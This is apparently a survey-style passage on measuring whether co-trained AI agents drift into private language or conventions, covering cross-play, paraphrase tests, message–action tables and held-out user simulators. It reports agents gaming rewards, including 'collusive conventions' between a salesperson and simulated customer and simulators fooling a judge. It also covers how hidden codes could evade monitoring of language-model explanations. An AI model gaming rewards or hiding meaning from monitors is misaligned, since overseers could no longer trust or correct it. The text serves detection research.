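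People's scores did improve in some cases, by 5 points with the reranker and from 0.69 to 0.75 with the fine-tuned speaker. But the fixed listener's scores overstated the improvement, even though its interpretation of English had not changed. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a study of language learning through communication, concludes more generally that a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift by tying messages to the text it learned from, but that a speaker may still exploit statistical quirks in the listener's responses. A model listener is a fair test only for speakers that have not been rewarded for scoring well with it.

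A listener model may share a speaker model's language habits even if the two were never trained together. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) paired an ordinary captioning model with an ordinary image-retrieval model, without training either further. The retriever had to pick the target frame from ten in the same video scene, where chance is 10%. Over 1,872 sets, it succeeded 27.9% of the time with the model's captions and 17.4% with human ones. This is surprising because the people had seen all ten frames and described what made the target different, while the captioner received only the target.

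The researchers then gave 1,044 of these sets to people. They chose every set that the retriever got right with the machine's caption and an equal number that it got wrong, so the retriever's 50% accuracy in the table is a result of this selection.

| Who chose the picture | With human captions | With machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| Retrieval model | 16.3% | 50.0% |

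The model's captions were in plain English, but people could hardly use them to identify the target frame. One read "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." To check whether the retriever was only ruling out the frames furthest from the target, Dessì and colleagues left just the target and its two nearest neighbours. The retriever was still right 48.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They don't know what information it was using. The captioner and the retriever both rely on the same image network, CLIP, which may well be why the retriever could use captions that people couldn't.

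The pair in this study were not co-trained, so they cannot have developed a convention together. The study shows that an outside model can score well on messages whose meaning a person would have to guess. An outside listener should share as few components and as little training data with the speaker as possible, and some human judgements are still needed to confirm that it responds as people do. In *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023), for instance, human workers did the same picture-finding task as the neural retriever and separately rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

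### Five hundred fixed instructions

In the picture game, researchers mostly test the speaker's behaviour with outsiders, but the listener can drift too. Jacob and colleagues studied listener drift in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds units such as archers, spearmen and dragons, and tries to destroy the opponent's base. An instructor agent gives orders in English, and an executor agent carries them out.

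The instructor can only pick orders, such as "attack with dragon", from the 500 most common instructions in a record of 5,392 games that people had played in pairs. The instructor and executor first learned to imitate those people, then trained together against scripted opponents, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. Since people used all of these orders, training cannot make any of them less fluent. Average perplexity might change slightly if the instructor came to favour different orders, but that would not show how the executor obeyed them.

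The researchers also tried the remedy that had worked in their signalling game, pairing one listener with several speakers. They trained a multitask executor with three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which. To test for drift, they then replaced the instructor with one trained only to imitate people, which still used the orders as people do. The table gives the percentage of games won under the original rules. The last column compares each executor's improvement over the imitation-only pair when it plays with the new instructor to its improvement when it plays with its own.

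| Executor | With its own instructor | With the imitation-only instructor | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 | 30.3 | – |
| Joint training | 65.7 | 48.4 | 51% |
| Joint training, three times as long | 86.9 | 59.2 | 51% |
| Multitask training | 76.5 | 60.7 | 66% |
| Multitask training, three times as long | 90.6 | 67.2 | 61% |

The drop after the swap reflects the new instructor's strategy as well as any change in meaning. The imitation-only instructor chooses weaker strategies, so even an executor that understood its messages perfectly would win fewer games. The multitask executor's higher score with the new instructor doesn't prove that it understood the messages better, because it also won more games with its own instructor and might just be better at fighting.

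The most informative comparison is between the joint executor with longer training and the multitask executor with shorter training. The joint executor leads by 10 points when each works with its own instructor, but trails by 1.5 points when both take orders from the same outside instructor. Because they share that instructor, its weak strategy cannot explain why the joint executor lost its lead. Some of the joint executor's skill must have depended on its own instructor, through changed meanings or through habits that fitted that instructor's style of play.

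The researchers repeated the swap with instructors that had trained under other rules. With the shorter training, the joint executor won 74.8%, 57.5% and 73.2% of games in three such variants, and the multitask executor won 88.3%, 72.9% and 87.3%. An executor that ignored its instructor would pass every swap test, so the researchers also checked that the orders mattered. When an instructor gave random orders in the first variant, the multitask executor's win rate fell from 88.3% to 33.2%.

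### Comparing what the order names with what the executor builds

Win rates show that something went wrong between the agents but not which words were involved, so Jacob and colleagues built a message–action table. They gave each executor randomly sampled orders and kept the cases in which the order named a unit to build and the executor started building a unit. The columns are the units named in the orders, the rows are the units the executor might build, and each cell gives the probability that the executor builds the row's unit after an order for the column's unit.

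If the executor always obeys, all the probability lies on the diagonal, where the unit built is the unit named. An executor that responds to "build swordman" by building spearmen 30% of the time adds 0.3 off the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries sum to 2.98 for the joint executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Each column can contribute at most 1, so these totals depend on how many units the table covers. With six kinds of unit, for example, the joint executor would have built something other than the named unit about half the time, and the multitask executor about a third of the time.

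Some of this mismatch may not be drift. The comparison covers the two trained executors but has no imitation-only executor as a baseline, so some of the mismatch may predate the agents' joint training. Human players probably don't build the named unit every time either, for example when they lack the resources. The difference between the two executors is therefore better evidence of drift than either executor's total.

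The table also shows that some words drifted further than others, particularly "swordman", which moved towards "spearman". The researchers explain that spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that accidentally misreads the order tends to win slightly more often, and training reinforces the mistake. Private conventions are usually arbitrary, but a developer could have predicted the direction of this change from the game's rules. The first words to check are therefore those that an agent would win more often by misreading.

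A message–action table needs orders with a clear literal meaning and actions that someone can list. "Build spearman" qualifies, but "defend the base" could justify many actions, and a remark in a negotiation may call for none. The table also misses any agreement between agents about things it doesn't record. If an executor came to treat "build archer" as a signal to build archers and attack at once, a table that recorded only the units built would still have every entry on the diagonal, where orders match actions.

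A similar change can happen within a single model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Sullivan and Koller point out that if such a model starts getting hard questions right while its written reasoning stays as wrong as before, it must now be reading that reasoning differently. They also give an example in which a small model's written reasoning on a word problem treats the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Someone who read only that reasoning would have to know the problem to notice the substitution.

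### Rewording the message before the partner reads it

In a paraphrase test, an uninvolved model rewrites a message, keeping its ordinary meaning, and the listener receives the rewrite instead of the original. The listener should do about as well as before if the pair relies on ordinary meaning, but worse if the pair has given private meanings to particular words, because the rewrite should remove those meanings. The test needs no human listeners and works on messages of any length.

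Published paraphrase tests of co-trained dialogue agents are hard to find. The best evidence comes from a different kind of pair. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained at the AI company Anthropic to make a language model's inner state readable. At any point in a text, that state is a long list of numbers called an activation. One model, the writer, describes the activation in English. The other, the reader, receives only the description and is trained to reconstruct the numbers. The two train together, and the writer's reward is higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

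This is effectively a co-trained speaker and listener that uses current language models in place of the small networks of 2020. The researchers say that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or even related to the activation. They keep it in English by first training both models on ordinary summaries and by adding a KL penalty. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. They have not seen a hidden code in their main runs but think that enough training would probably produce one.

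Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a paraphrase test on a publicly released pair of this kind. He had an outside model reword the descriptions of 60 activations and measured how much the reader's reconstruction changed. On his scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as substituting a description from a different conversation. The median score for rewording was only 0.021, although he had predicted substantial damage. When he kept the words but shuffled their order, the median was 0.152.

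Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares lies in the order of words rather than the words themselves. The first result counts against a private vocabulary. The shuffling result is weaker evidence of a private convention, because word order also carries meaning in ordinary English, so a person would struggle with a shuffled description too.

Some results suggest partner-specific wording. The outside model's rewrites did more damage than substitutions to which the writer itself assigned high probability, even when the amount of changed text was the same. Most rewrites were harmless, but 5% scored above 0.25 even though a separate model had classified their meaning as unchanged. Nobody could tell which ones by reading them. An average would hide such cases, so a paraphrase test should report the worst rewrites as well as the typical one.

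The study covers one pair of agents from one training run, and the outside model that rewrites their messages shares their base model. If all three inherited an odd use of some word from that base model, the rewriter could preserve it without anyone noticing. Using a person or another developer's model as the rewriter would make the test stricter.

### Changing what the message claims

A listener that ignores its messages will pass any paraphrase test, since rewording can't affect it. The paraphrase test therefore needs a second test alongside it that changes the meaning but keeps the wording almost the same. An ordinary reader should react more strongly to this change than to a paraphrase.

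By contrast, rewording a description increased the error of Denamganaï's reader more than making one of its claims false. He made each false version by changing a single claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in an account of a conversation about trademark compliance. The true description led to a better reconstruction than the false one in 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47% to 73%), where chance is 50%. A false claim added 0.06 degrees to the reader's error on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees.

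The reader preferred the right description to one of another conversation in all 320 comparisons, so it was using the text. It used the general subject and much of the detail, but one wrong detail hardly affected it. This is because the writer and reader are rewarded for descriptions that lead to roughly the right numbers, and swapping one legal term for another barely changes those numbers. A pair can thus avoid private conventions and still put very little weight on whether a particular statement is true.

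Larger changes in a description's meaning do affect the reader's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of a model that was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced every mention of rabbits with mice, "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house", and had the reader turn both versions into numbers. When they added the difference between the two sets of numbers to the original model's inner state, "rabbit" disappeared from its rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and they chose this example as an illustration, but it suggests that the reader encodes "mouse" with roughly its ordinary meaning.

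Researchers can also delete part of a message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that removing true claims from a description harms reconstruction more than removing false ones, which would be surprising if the claims only served to carry a code. Deletion can also show that seemingly meaningless text contributes to a model's performance. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who removed illegible passages from the reasoning of advanced models and found that their performance fell considerably.

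Rewording and deletion may both fail to expose the kind of agreement behind "Mike has a hat". If the pair's rule is to mention the hat when the picture is dark, "Mike is wearing a hat" will work just as well, because it still mentions the hat. Rewording can only remove conventions about phrasing, so a private meaning carried by the choice of topic can survive it.

### Which measure detects which kind of drift

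The entries below assume that the measure had no part in training.

| Measure | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under a text-only reference model | Yes | Seldom | No | It depends only on the words, and a false or coded sentence can be ordinary English. |
| Probability of the message given the picture or situation | Yes | Yes, if the reference model knows the situation well | No | A true sentence scores well whatever the listener takes it to mean. |
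| Word overlap with human descriptions | Partly | Partly | No | It exposes missing and substituted words but takes no account of the listener's response. |
| Message–action table | No | Yes, on the listener's side | Only for features that the table records | It compares the response with the literal order. |
| Rewording before the partner reads | Usually | Yes, if the odd meaning belongs to particular words | Only if the agreement depends on wording | Ordinary meaning survives a good paraphrase. An agreement about what to mention survives it too. |
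| Changing one claim | No | Yes, on the listener's side | Sometimes | A listener that relies on literal content should respond to the change. A weak response can also mean that the reward doesn't depend on that detail. |
| Matched score minus an outside model's score | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the model shares the pair's habits | The outside model took no part in the pair's agreements, but it may not read as people do. |
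| Matched score minus the score with people | Yes | Yes | Yes | People supply the ordinary reading. The gap doesn't identify the kind of drift, and differences in skill or strategy also affect it. |

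## What does pairing agents from separate training runs show?

A private convention is partly arbitrary, so repeating the training with a different random seed will often produce a different convention. (The seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the tasks.) An agent from one run can therefore serve as an outsider for testing an agent from another. Researchers call this test cross-play, and it is cheaper than hiring human listeners.

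### The cross-play matrix

The developer trains *n* pairs with the same code, tasks and reward, changing only the seed. Suppose each pair has a speaker and a listener. After training, the developer freezes all the agents and has every speaker play with every listener on the same tasks. The results fill a square table in which *M*(*i*, *j*) is the average score of run *i*'s speaker with run *j*'s listener. The diagonal entries, where *i* = *j*, are the matched scores. The cross-partner gap is

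gap = (mean of the *n* diagonal entries) − (mean of the other *n*(*n* − 1) entries).

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) averages the results from the two seatings when an agent's role depends only on where it sits, as in many card games, so each run supplies the first player once and the second player once.

The invented numbers below are success rates for a game with two pictures, where guessing gives 50%.

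| | Listener A | Listener B | Listener C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 94 | 90 | 54 |
| Speaker B | 88 | 92 | 50 |
| Speaker C | 54 | 48 | 96 |

Agents from the same run average 94 (the diagonal entries), and agents from different runs average 64 (the other six entries), a gap of 30 points. But no mixed pair scored close to 64. Runs A and B ended up with the same convention, so their agents average 89 when paired with each other. Run C ended up with a different convention, and its agents do little better than guessing when paired with agents from A or B. Run C's agents score 96 with each other, so they can play the game well.

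A developer who had trained only A and B would have found a gap of 4 points, compared with 41 for A and C. Real matrices can look like this too. The one in *ConventionPlay* (2026) contains distinct clusters of compatible and incompatible agents, and Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to bunch around several values. They recommend training enough seeds to observe all of these values, and trained eight for each version of their program. Publishing the whole matrix helps because the clusters aren't visible in the mean.

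The entries are also not independent. Run C appears in four of the six mixed pairs in the example, so one unusual run can dominate the average. Wolski and colleagues use only one pairing per run to get valid error margins. They also discard versions of the program whose agents play badly even with their own partners.

Wolski and colleagues tested whether changing only the seed makes a new partner different enough. Two teams that built the same method separately would also make different choices in their code, so the researchers varied details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers. In a cooperative game called Yokai, the average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between versions. They tested only one game and one method, but for that method, changing the seed was a reasonable substitute for rewriting the program.

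A gap can arise without any private convention, because a new partner may lead an agent into situations it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of a cooperative cooking game, describes a way to check for this. Training games start from situations recorded when agents from different runs played together. Each agent still trains only with its own partner, so the runs have no chance to agree on a convention. If this training closes the gap, unfamiliar situations were the cause. A similar check for dialogue agents could start training conversations from openings that pairs from different runs had produced.

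### Simulators and partners from other algorithms

When one side is an assistant and the other a user simulator, the roles are no longer interchangeable. The rows of the matrix are assistants and the columns are simulators. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that scores under different test simulators are not directly comparable, because some simulators are easier to satisfy than others.

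The full matrix can still isolate the effect of training together. Suppose each score is the sum of the assistant's skill, the simulator's easiness and a bonus if the two trained together. Subtracting the off-diagonal mean from the diagonal mean then leaves only the bonus. Skill and easiness cancel because every assistant and every simulator has the same weight in both means. They don't cancel if some cells are missing.

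In a small experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained one assistant with a fixed 20-billion-parameter model as the simulated customer and another with a fixed 120-billion-parameter model. They then tested both assistants with both customers on 34 retail tasks. Partway through training, the assistant trained with the smaller customer was 3.9 points better with that customer, and the other was 8.8 points better with the larger one. The matching bonus is the average of these differences, about 6.4 points. Each assistant had only one training run, so the researchers don't treat the pattern as stable.

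Partners can also come from a different training algorithm. This is a stricter test, because agents from separate runs of one algorithm may all learn the same habits. It is also harder to interpret, because a low score may only mean that the other algorithm produces weak players. The fairest approach is to pair several agents with the same outside partner and compare their scores, as in the MiniRTS test.

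### Other-Play and the card game Hanabi

The test goes back to *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without having practiced together. The paper illustrates why self-play is poor preparation for this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point with their own partner. If two agents from separate runs have each settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

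Hu and colleagues then studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can use a turn to give a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Pairs can give these hints private meanings. In one case, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

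Their method, other-play, shuffles the colour names separately for each agent in every training game. A convention tied to one colour then no longer helps, because the partner sees that colour under another name. They added other-play to an existing self-play method, with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable. For each combination, they trained 12 agents (four network designs with three seeds each) and had every pair play 10,000 games.

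| Training | Matched score | Cross-play score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The four matched scores differ by less than 0.2 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. The 12 agents varied in network design as well as seed, so the gaps reflect both. Other-play also left some conventions in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled.

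Self-play does not always lead to such gaps. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate runs did about as well with one another as with their own training partners. The driving task involves no language, and Hanabi allows only fixed hints, so we can't infer from either result how large the gap would be for agents that speak English.

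### Language-model agents without co-training

Most recent cross-play tests of language models use prompted agents rather than co-trained ones. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on a game with two equally good codes. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can tell Bob which by turning a light on or off. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a right guess and loses them 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5. If Bob shares Alice's code with probability *p* and always guesses, signalling earns 20*p* − 10 points on average. This exceeds the guaranteed 5 only when *p* is above 0.75, so Alice should signal only if she is fairly sure that Bob shares her code.

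Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. In one failed game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, then settled on "on" for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that "on" for dog was the natural convention. Some smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, chose the safe option of removing the wall.

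Two agents with the same weights did not always agree. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that they were playing with an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, but it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to write programs that played both roles. The two halves of one program worked together better than halves of programs that the same model had written on separate occasions.

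In Hanabi, prompted language models seem less dependent on particular partners than the agents of 2020. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports average scores of 14.9 for teams of Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for teams of o4-mini. Teams with one Grok player and one or more o4-mini players scored in between. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, but we would expect it if both models interpret hints in roughly their ordinary sense and differ mainly in skill. These models had never trained together on the game, so the result doesn't show how co-training would affect them.

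### Agents that fail with their own copies

A developer with only one training run can pair an agent with a copy of itself. In self-play, this gives the matched score, because the copy is the training partner. The test is useful when the two sides are trained with separate weights.

In *From Grunts to Grammar* (2025), Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues trained agents to forage on a five-by-five grid. Each agent sees only the squares around it and the value of one of two items. The agents succeed only if both pick up the more valuable item at the same time. Each agent sends one of four symbols at every step, and the symbols have no meaning at the start of training.

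| Training | Success with a training partner | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Three agents, in changing pairs | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| Two agents, sometimes with their own copies | 96.8% | 96.8% |

A pair of agents can succeed with two codes, one for each direction. If agent A sends code 1 and reads code 2, while agent B sends code 2 and reads code 1, they understand each other perfectly. Two copies of A can't communicate, because both send code 1 and neither can read it. Agents trained with the other two methods did well with their copies, so copies are not bad partners in general. Training with two different partners was enough for an agent to understand its own messages, even though it had never received them in training.

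Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also trained 15 agents in a ring, each only with its two neighbours. When agents also trained with copies of themselves, success fell gradually as the distance between two agents in the ring grew. But even agents that had never trained together were linked through a chain of shared partners, so pairing them is a weaker test than pairing agents from separate runs.

In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the copy test on language models that negotiate in English. The agents divide books, hats and balls, a task that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained some agents against a fixed partner and also co-trained a pair with separate weights, rewarding each agent for its own share of the items. Each agent in the pair sometimes played against earlier versions of the other to steady the training. The table gives the percentage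 of 1,000 test negotiations that ended in agreement. The trained agents all started from Qwen-3.5-9B, and none had trained with GLM-5.2.

| Agent | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| Trained against fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| First agent of the co-trained pair | 97.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
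| Second agent of the co-trained pair | 97.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 |
| GLM-5.2, not trained on the task | – | 95.2 | 84.4 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, not trained on the task | – | 84.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 |

(Both studies use "cross" for play between co-trained partners. The foraging study calls the matched score "Cross-SR", and *IB-RL* calls it "cross-play".)

Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that the agents trained against a fixed partner had learned to exploit regularities in that partner's behavior. This fits the agent trained against Qwen, which lost 30 points with DeepSeek. It fits the agent trained against DeepSeek less well, since that agent did slightly better with GLM-5.2, another advanced model that it had not trained with, than with DeepSeek itself. It failed mainly when paired with a copy of itself.

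A change in strategy explains this failure more easily than a change in language. Like the stubborn negotiators of 2017, the agent may hold out until its partner gives way, and two copies that both do this may never agree. If the agent had developed a private form of English, GLM-5.2 should have had trouble understanding it too. But the researchers measured deals, not wording, so they can't rule out that the agent, much like the foraging agents, learned phrases that other models understand but it cannot. Badly formatted replies, which count as failures after two retries, could also contribute.

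The two co-trained agents reached agreement 97.4% of the time with each other and about 71% of the time with copies of themselves. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to conventions specific to the pair. But both agents did very well with outside models, which would be unlikely if they relied on a private language. Deals between copies captured about 89% of the best possible joint value, the same as deals within the pair, so the copies seem to have understood each other when they agreed. This figure excludes failed negotiations, where misunderstandings would be most common. The pair's deals were also lopsided, which is one sign that the agents' strategies were fitted to each other. The second agent got items worth 81% of what it would have had from taking everything, while the first got 56%.

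An agent's own copy is also not a neutral partner. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no training on this task, agreed with its own copy only 75.3% of the time, not far above the co-trained agents. The pattern changes with model size. When the researchers repeated the co-training with a 4-billion-parameter model, the two agents agreed 51.7% of the time with each other, about 64% with their own copies and between 59% and 72% with outside models. The smaller pair therefore did worse together than with other partners, and a private convention would not explain this negative cross-partner gap.

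A researcher could test whether the negotiations failed because of language or strategy. After each offer, the researcher could ask the listening agent who would get which items and compare its answer with a human's reading of the same message. The failure was strategic if the agent understood the offers and refused them, but if it misread them, the language had changed.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing a private convention. In a telephone sales task, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained the salesperson and the simulated customer on one shared reward. They report that the two agents developed "collusive conventions", patterns that raised the reward without producing real sales success. The salesperson was then tested on 500 customer profiles played by GPT-5.5. It won over the customer in at least one of three calls for 38.0% of the profiles, compared with 89.6% when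 each side had trained on its own reward. The paper includes no examples of the conventions, so we cannot tell whether words had changed meaning or the simulated customer had become too easy to persuade.

### Re-pairing transcripts as pseudo-dyads

Two agents who talk about the same picture will share many words even if they have no private convention. To measure how much of their wording is specific to the partner, researchers combine speakers from different conversations into artificial dialogues and use these as a baseline. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) did this with people, building 66 such dialogues from speakers who had described the same objects but had never talked to each other.

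Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, applied the method to pairs of GPT-5 agents and compared them with human pairs. The players repeatedly described abstract shapes so a partner could find them on a board. The researchers matched a round from one pair with a round from another where the players described the same shape at about the same stage of the game. As far as possible, they also matched the number of turns and whether the round succeeded. They combined one player from each round into a "pseudo-dyad", a pair with the same task but no shared history. If real pairs share more wording than pseudo-dyads, the difference probably comes from their interaction.

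In human pairs, about one in five turns contained a phrase that both partners used. This was rare in pseudo-dyads (odds ratio 6.85). For GPT-5, the overlap was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-dyads. The agents used much the same long descriptions with every partner, averaging about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for humans.

However, overlap was so close to 100% that this measure could show almost no effect of the partner. The agents' description lengths are better evidence. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. The agents also had fewer chances to develop short names, because their sessions ended whenever one of them gave away a shape's label. They described each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

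These agents adapted only within a conversation, but the same method could compare co-trained pairs from different runs. Using only saved transcripts, a developer would splice one speaker's turns with those of a partner from another run, then check whether real pairs share unusual words that spliced pairs don't. If both partners had picked up a habit like using "punk" for "child", it would probably stand out.

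Pseudo-dyads can't show whether the new partners would have understood each other, since the partners never talked. They also don't work when only one side sends messages, as in the picture game. They would miss a pair like the two-agent foragers, who understood each other almost perfectly even though their messages in the same situation matched only about 21% of the time. They may also miss a pair that gives a private meaning to a common sentence like "Mike has a hat", because the words may be just as frequent in every run.

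### Habits that all the runs share

If capable agents do much worse with partners from other training runs than with partners from their own, that is good evidence that something in their behaviour is specific to each run. Doing about as well with both is much weaker evidence that people will understand them, because agents from different runs may share habits that people lack.

Hu and colleagues tested a self-play Hanabi agent from earlier work with 20 members of a board-game club. The agent scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, but averaged 9.15 with the club members. Their skill explains some of that drop, since they knew the game but were not experts. It doesn't explain all of it, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play.

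A method can almost eliminate the gap between seeds without much improving scores with human-like partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a way to train agents that don't rely on conventions. The table gives scores for three-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with Clone Bot, a model trained on human games. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) also uses Clone Bot as a stand-in for people.

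| Training | Matched score | With other seeds | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

The gap between seeds shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.1, but the score with Clone Bot rises by less than one point. Clone Bot may be a weaker player than the trained agents, which would lower both scores in the last column. Even so, someone who looked only at the gap between seeds would greatly overestimate the improvement.

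The Hanabi agents started from random weights, so any habits they shared came from the game and the training method. Runs that start from the same pretrained language model share much more. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of a model on games in which players chose simultaneously without communicating. In one game, the players had to pick the same option to earn anything but disagreed about which option was better. Both copies chose option A and earned 3 and 2 points, whereas players who randomised as game theory prescribes would have averaged 1.2 each. The copies had no shared experience of the game, so they probably agreed because they had the same weights.

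Co-training could build on such a habit in every run. If a base model already tends to read "light on" as "cat", agents from every seed may adopt that code and do perfectly in cross-play, while a person who expects the opposite gets every animal wrong. The task can also push every run towards the same change. Agents in a second MiniRTS run, for example, would have had the same incentive to read "swordman" as "spearman". Cross-play between seeds is good at exposing arbitrary conventions, but it can miss changes with a common cause.

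Partners built on other companies' models share fewer of these habits. A partner trained only on human conversations is an even better held-out partner, as long as it hasn't also learned from text written by chatbots.

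## What does testing with held-out user simulators show?

A held-out simulator is a user simulator that the agent did not train with. For testing an assistant, it has an advantage over a partner from another training run because it takes the role that a person will later take. How informative the result is depends on what the test simulator shares with the training simulator and how closely either resembles people.

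### What to hold out

A typical simulator is a language model (the base model) with a prompt that gives it a goal and sometimes a persona, such as an impatient customer. Some developers also fine-tune the base model on real conversations. A separate model, the judge, often reads each finished conversation and sets the agent's reward. A developer can replace any of these parts for the test.

| What the developer replaces | A lower score can expose reliance on | What the test can still miss |
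|---|---|---|
| Prompt and persona | One kind of simulated user, for example one who always explains everything | Habits of the base model |
| Base model | One model's way of writing and reading | Habits that most chat assistants share |
| Training data | The people, topics and period in one collection of conversations | Habits of the base model |
| Reward judge | One judge's tastes, such as a liking for long answers | Tastes that most judge models share |

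Changing only the simulator's prompt is usually the weakest test. Suppose an agent learns that its simulated users accept any plan with bullet points. If that tendency comes from the base model, the same model with a new persona will probably accept such plans too, and the agent's score won't fall.

A model can also overfit to the judge, even though the judge takes no part in the conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, where they trained simulators rather than assistants. Their judge compared a real person's reply with the simulator's and rated, from 1 to 7, which one the person had written. In early runs, the simulators learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so the researchers stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5.

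They then tested the simulators with a different judge model and with 360 people. On Reddit discussions, the new judge favored their method over a rival method that rewarded similarity to the real reply. People saw no clear difference, choosing the simulated reply over the real one 50% of the time for the new method and 52% for the rival. The Reddit task was hard for people, so they may have missed a real improvement. But the second judge may also have had some of the same biases as the first.

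### Early tests in dialogue research

Testing across simulators is about twenty years old. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea to a 2005 paper by Schatzmann and colleagues. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) also cites work from 2005 for the observation that an agent overfitted to one simulator may do badly with another simulator or with people.

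Shi and colleagues built six user simulators for a restaurant-booking task, three that followed hand-written rules and three that had learned from human dialogues. They trained one system against each simulator, then had every system hold 200 conversations with every simulator. The systems chose from six kinds of action and spoke in fixed templates, so their language couldn't drift.

Two of the rule-based simulators followed the same plan, but one spoke in templates and the other reused sentences from human dialogues. The system trained with the template simulator succeeded in 97.5% of conversations with it but only 54.0% with the other. The system trained on human sentences did better with the template simulator (96.0%) than with its own (90.0%).

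Shi and colleagues also had 100 crowd workers try each system and report whether it had solved their problem. The system with the best matched score, 99.0%, ranked fifth of six in the human reports, and the system that ranked first had the second-lowest matched score. Ranking the systems by their average scores with the five simulators each hadn't trained with gives almost the same order as the human reports, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with about −0.1 for the matched scores. Six systems are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference between them is large.

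The held-out scores were much worse at predicting how often people would succeed. One system averaged a 50% success rate with held-out simulators, while people gave it 82%, with partial solutions counted as half.

### Assistants that differ only in their training simulator

The fullest recent test is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each against a different simulator, and kept everything else the same. In each conversation, the simulator receives a summary of what a real user wanted, and the assistant has to work out the goal without the summary in up to five rounds of messages. Two judge models with access to the summary each score the conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant's reward is the average of the two scores.

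The four training simulators all use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as their base model:

- The basic role-player follows a prompt to act as a user.
- The role-player with real openings starts each conversation with a message that a person wrote, then makes up the rest.
- The role-player with personas also receives a randomly chosen instruction, for example to be impatient.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned from the user's side of about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

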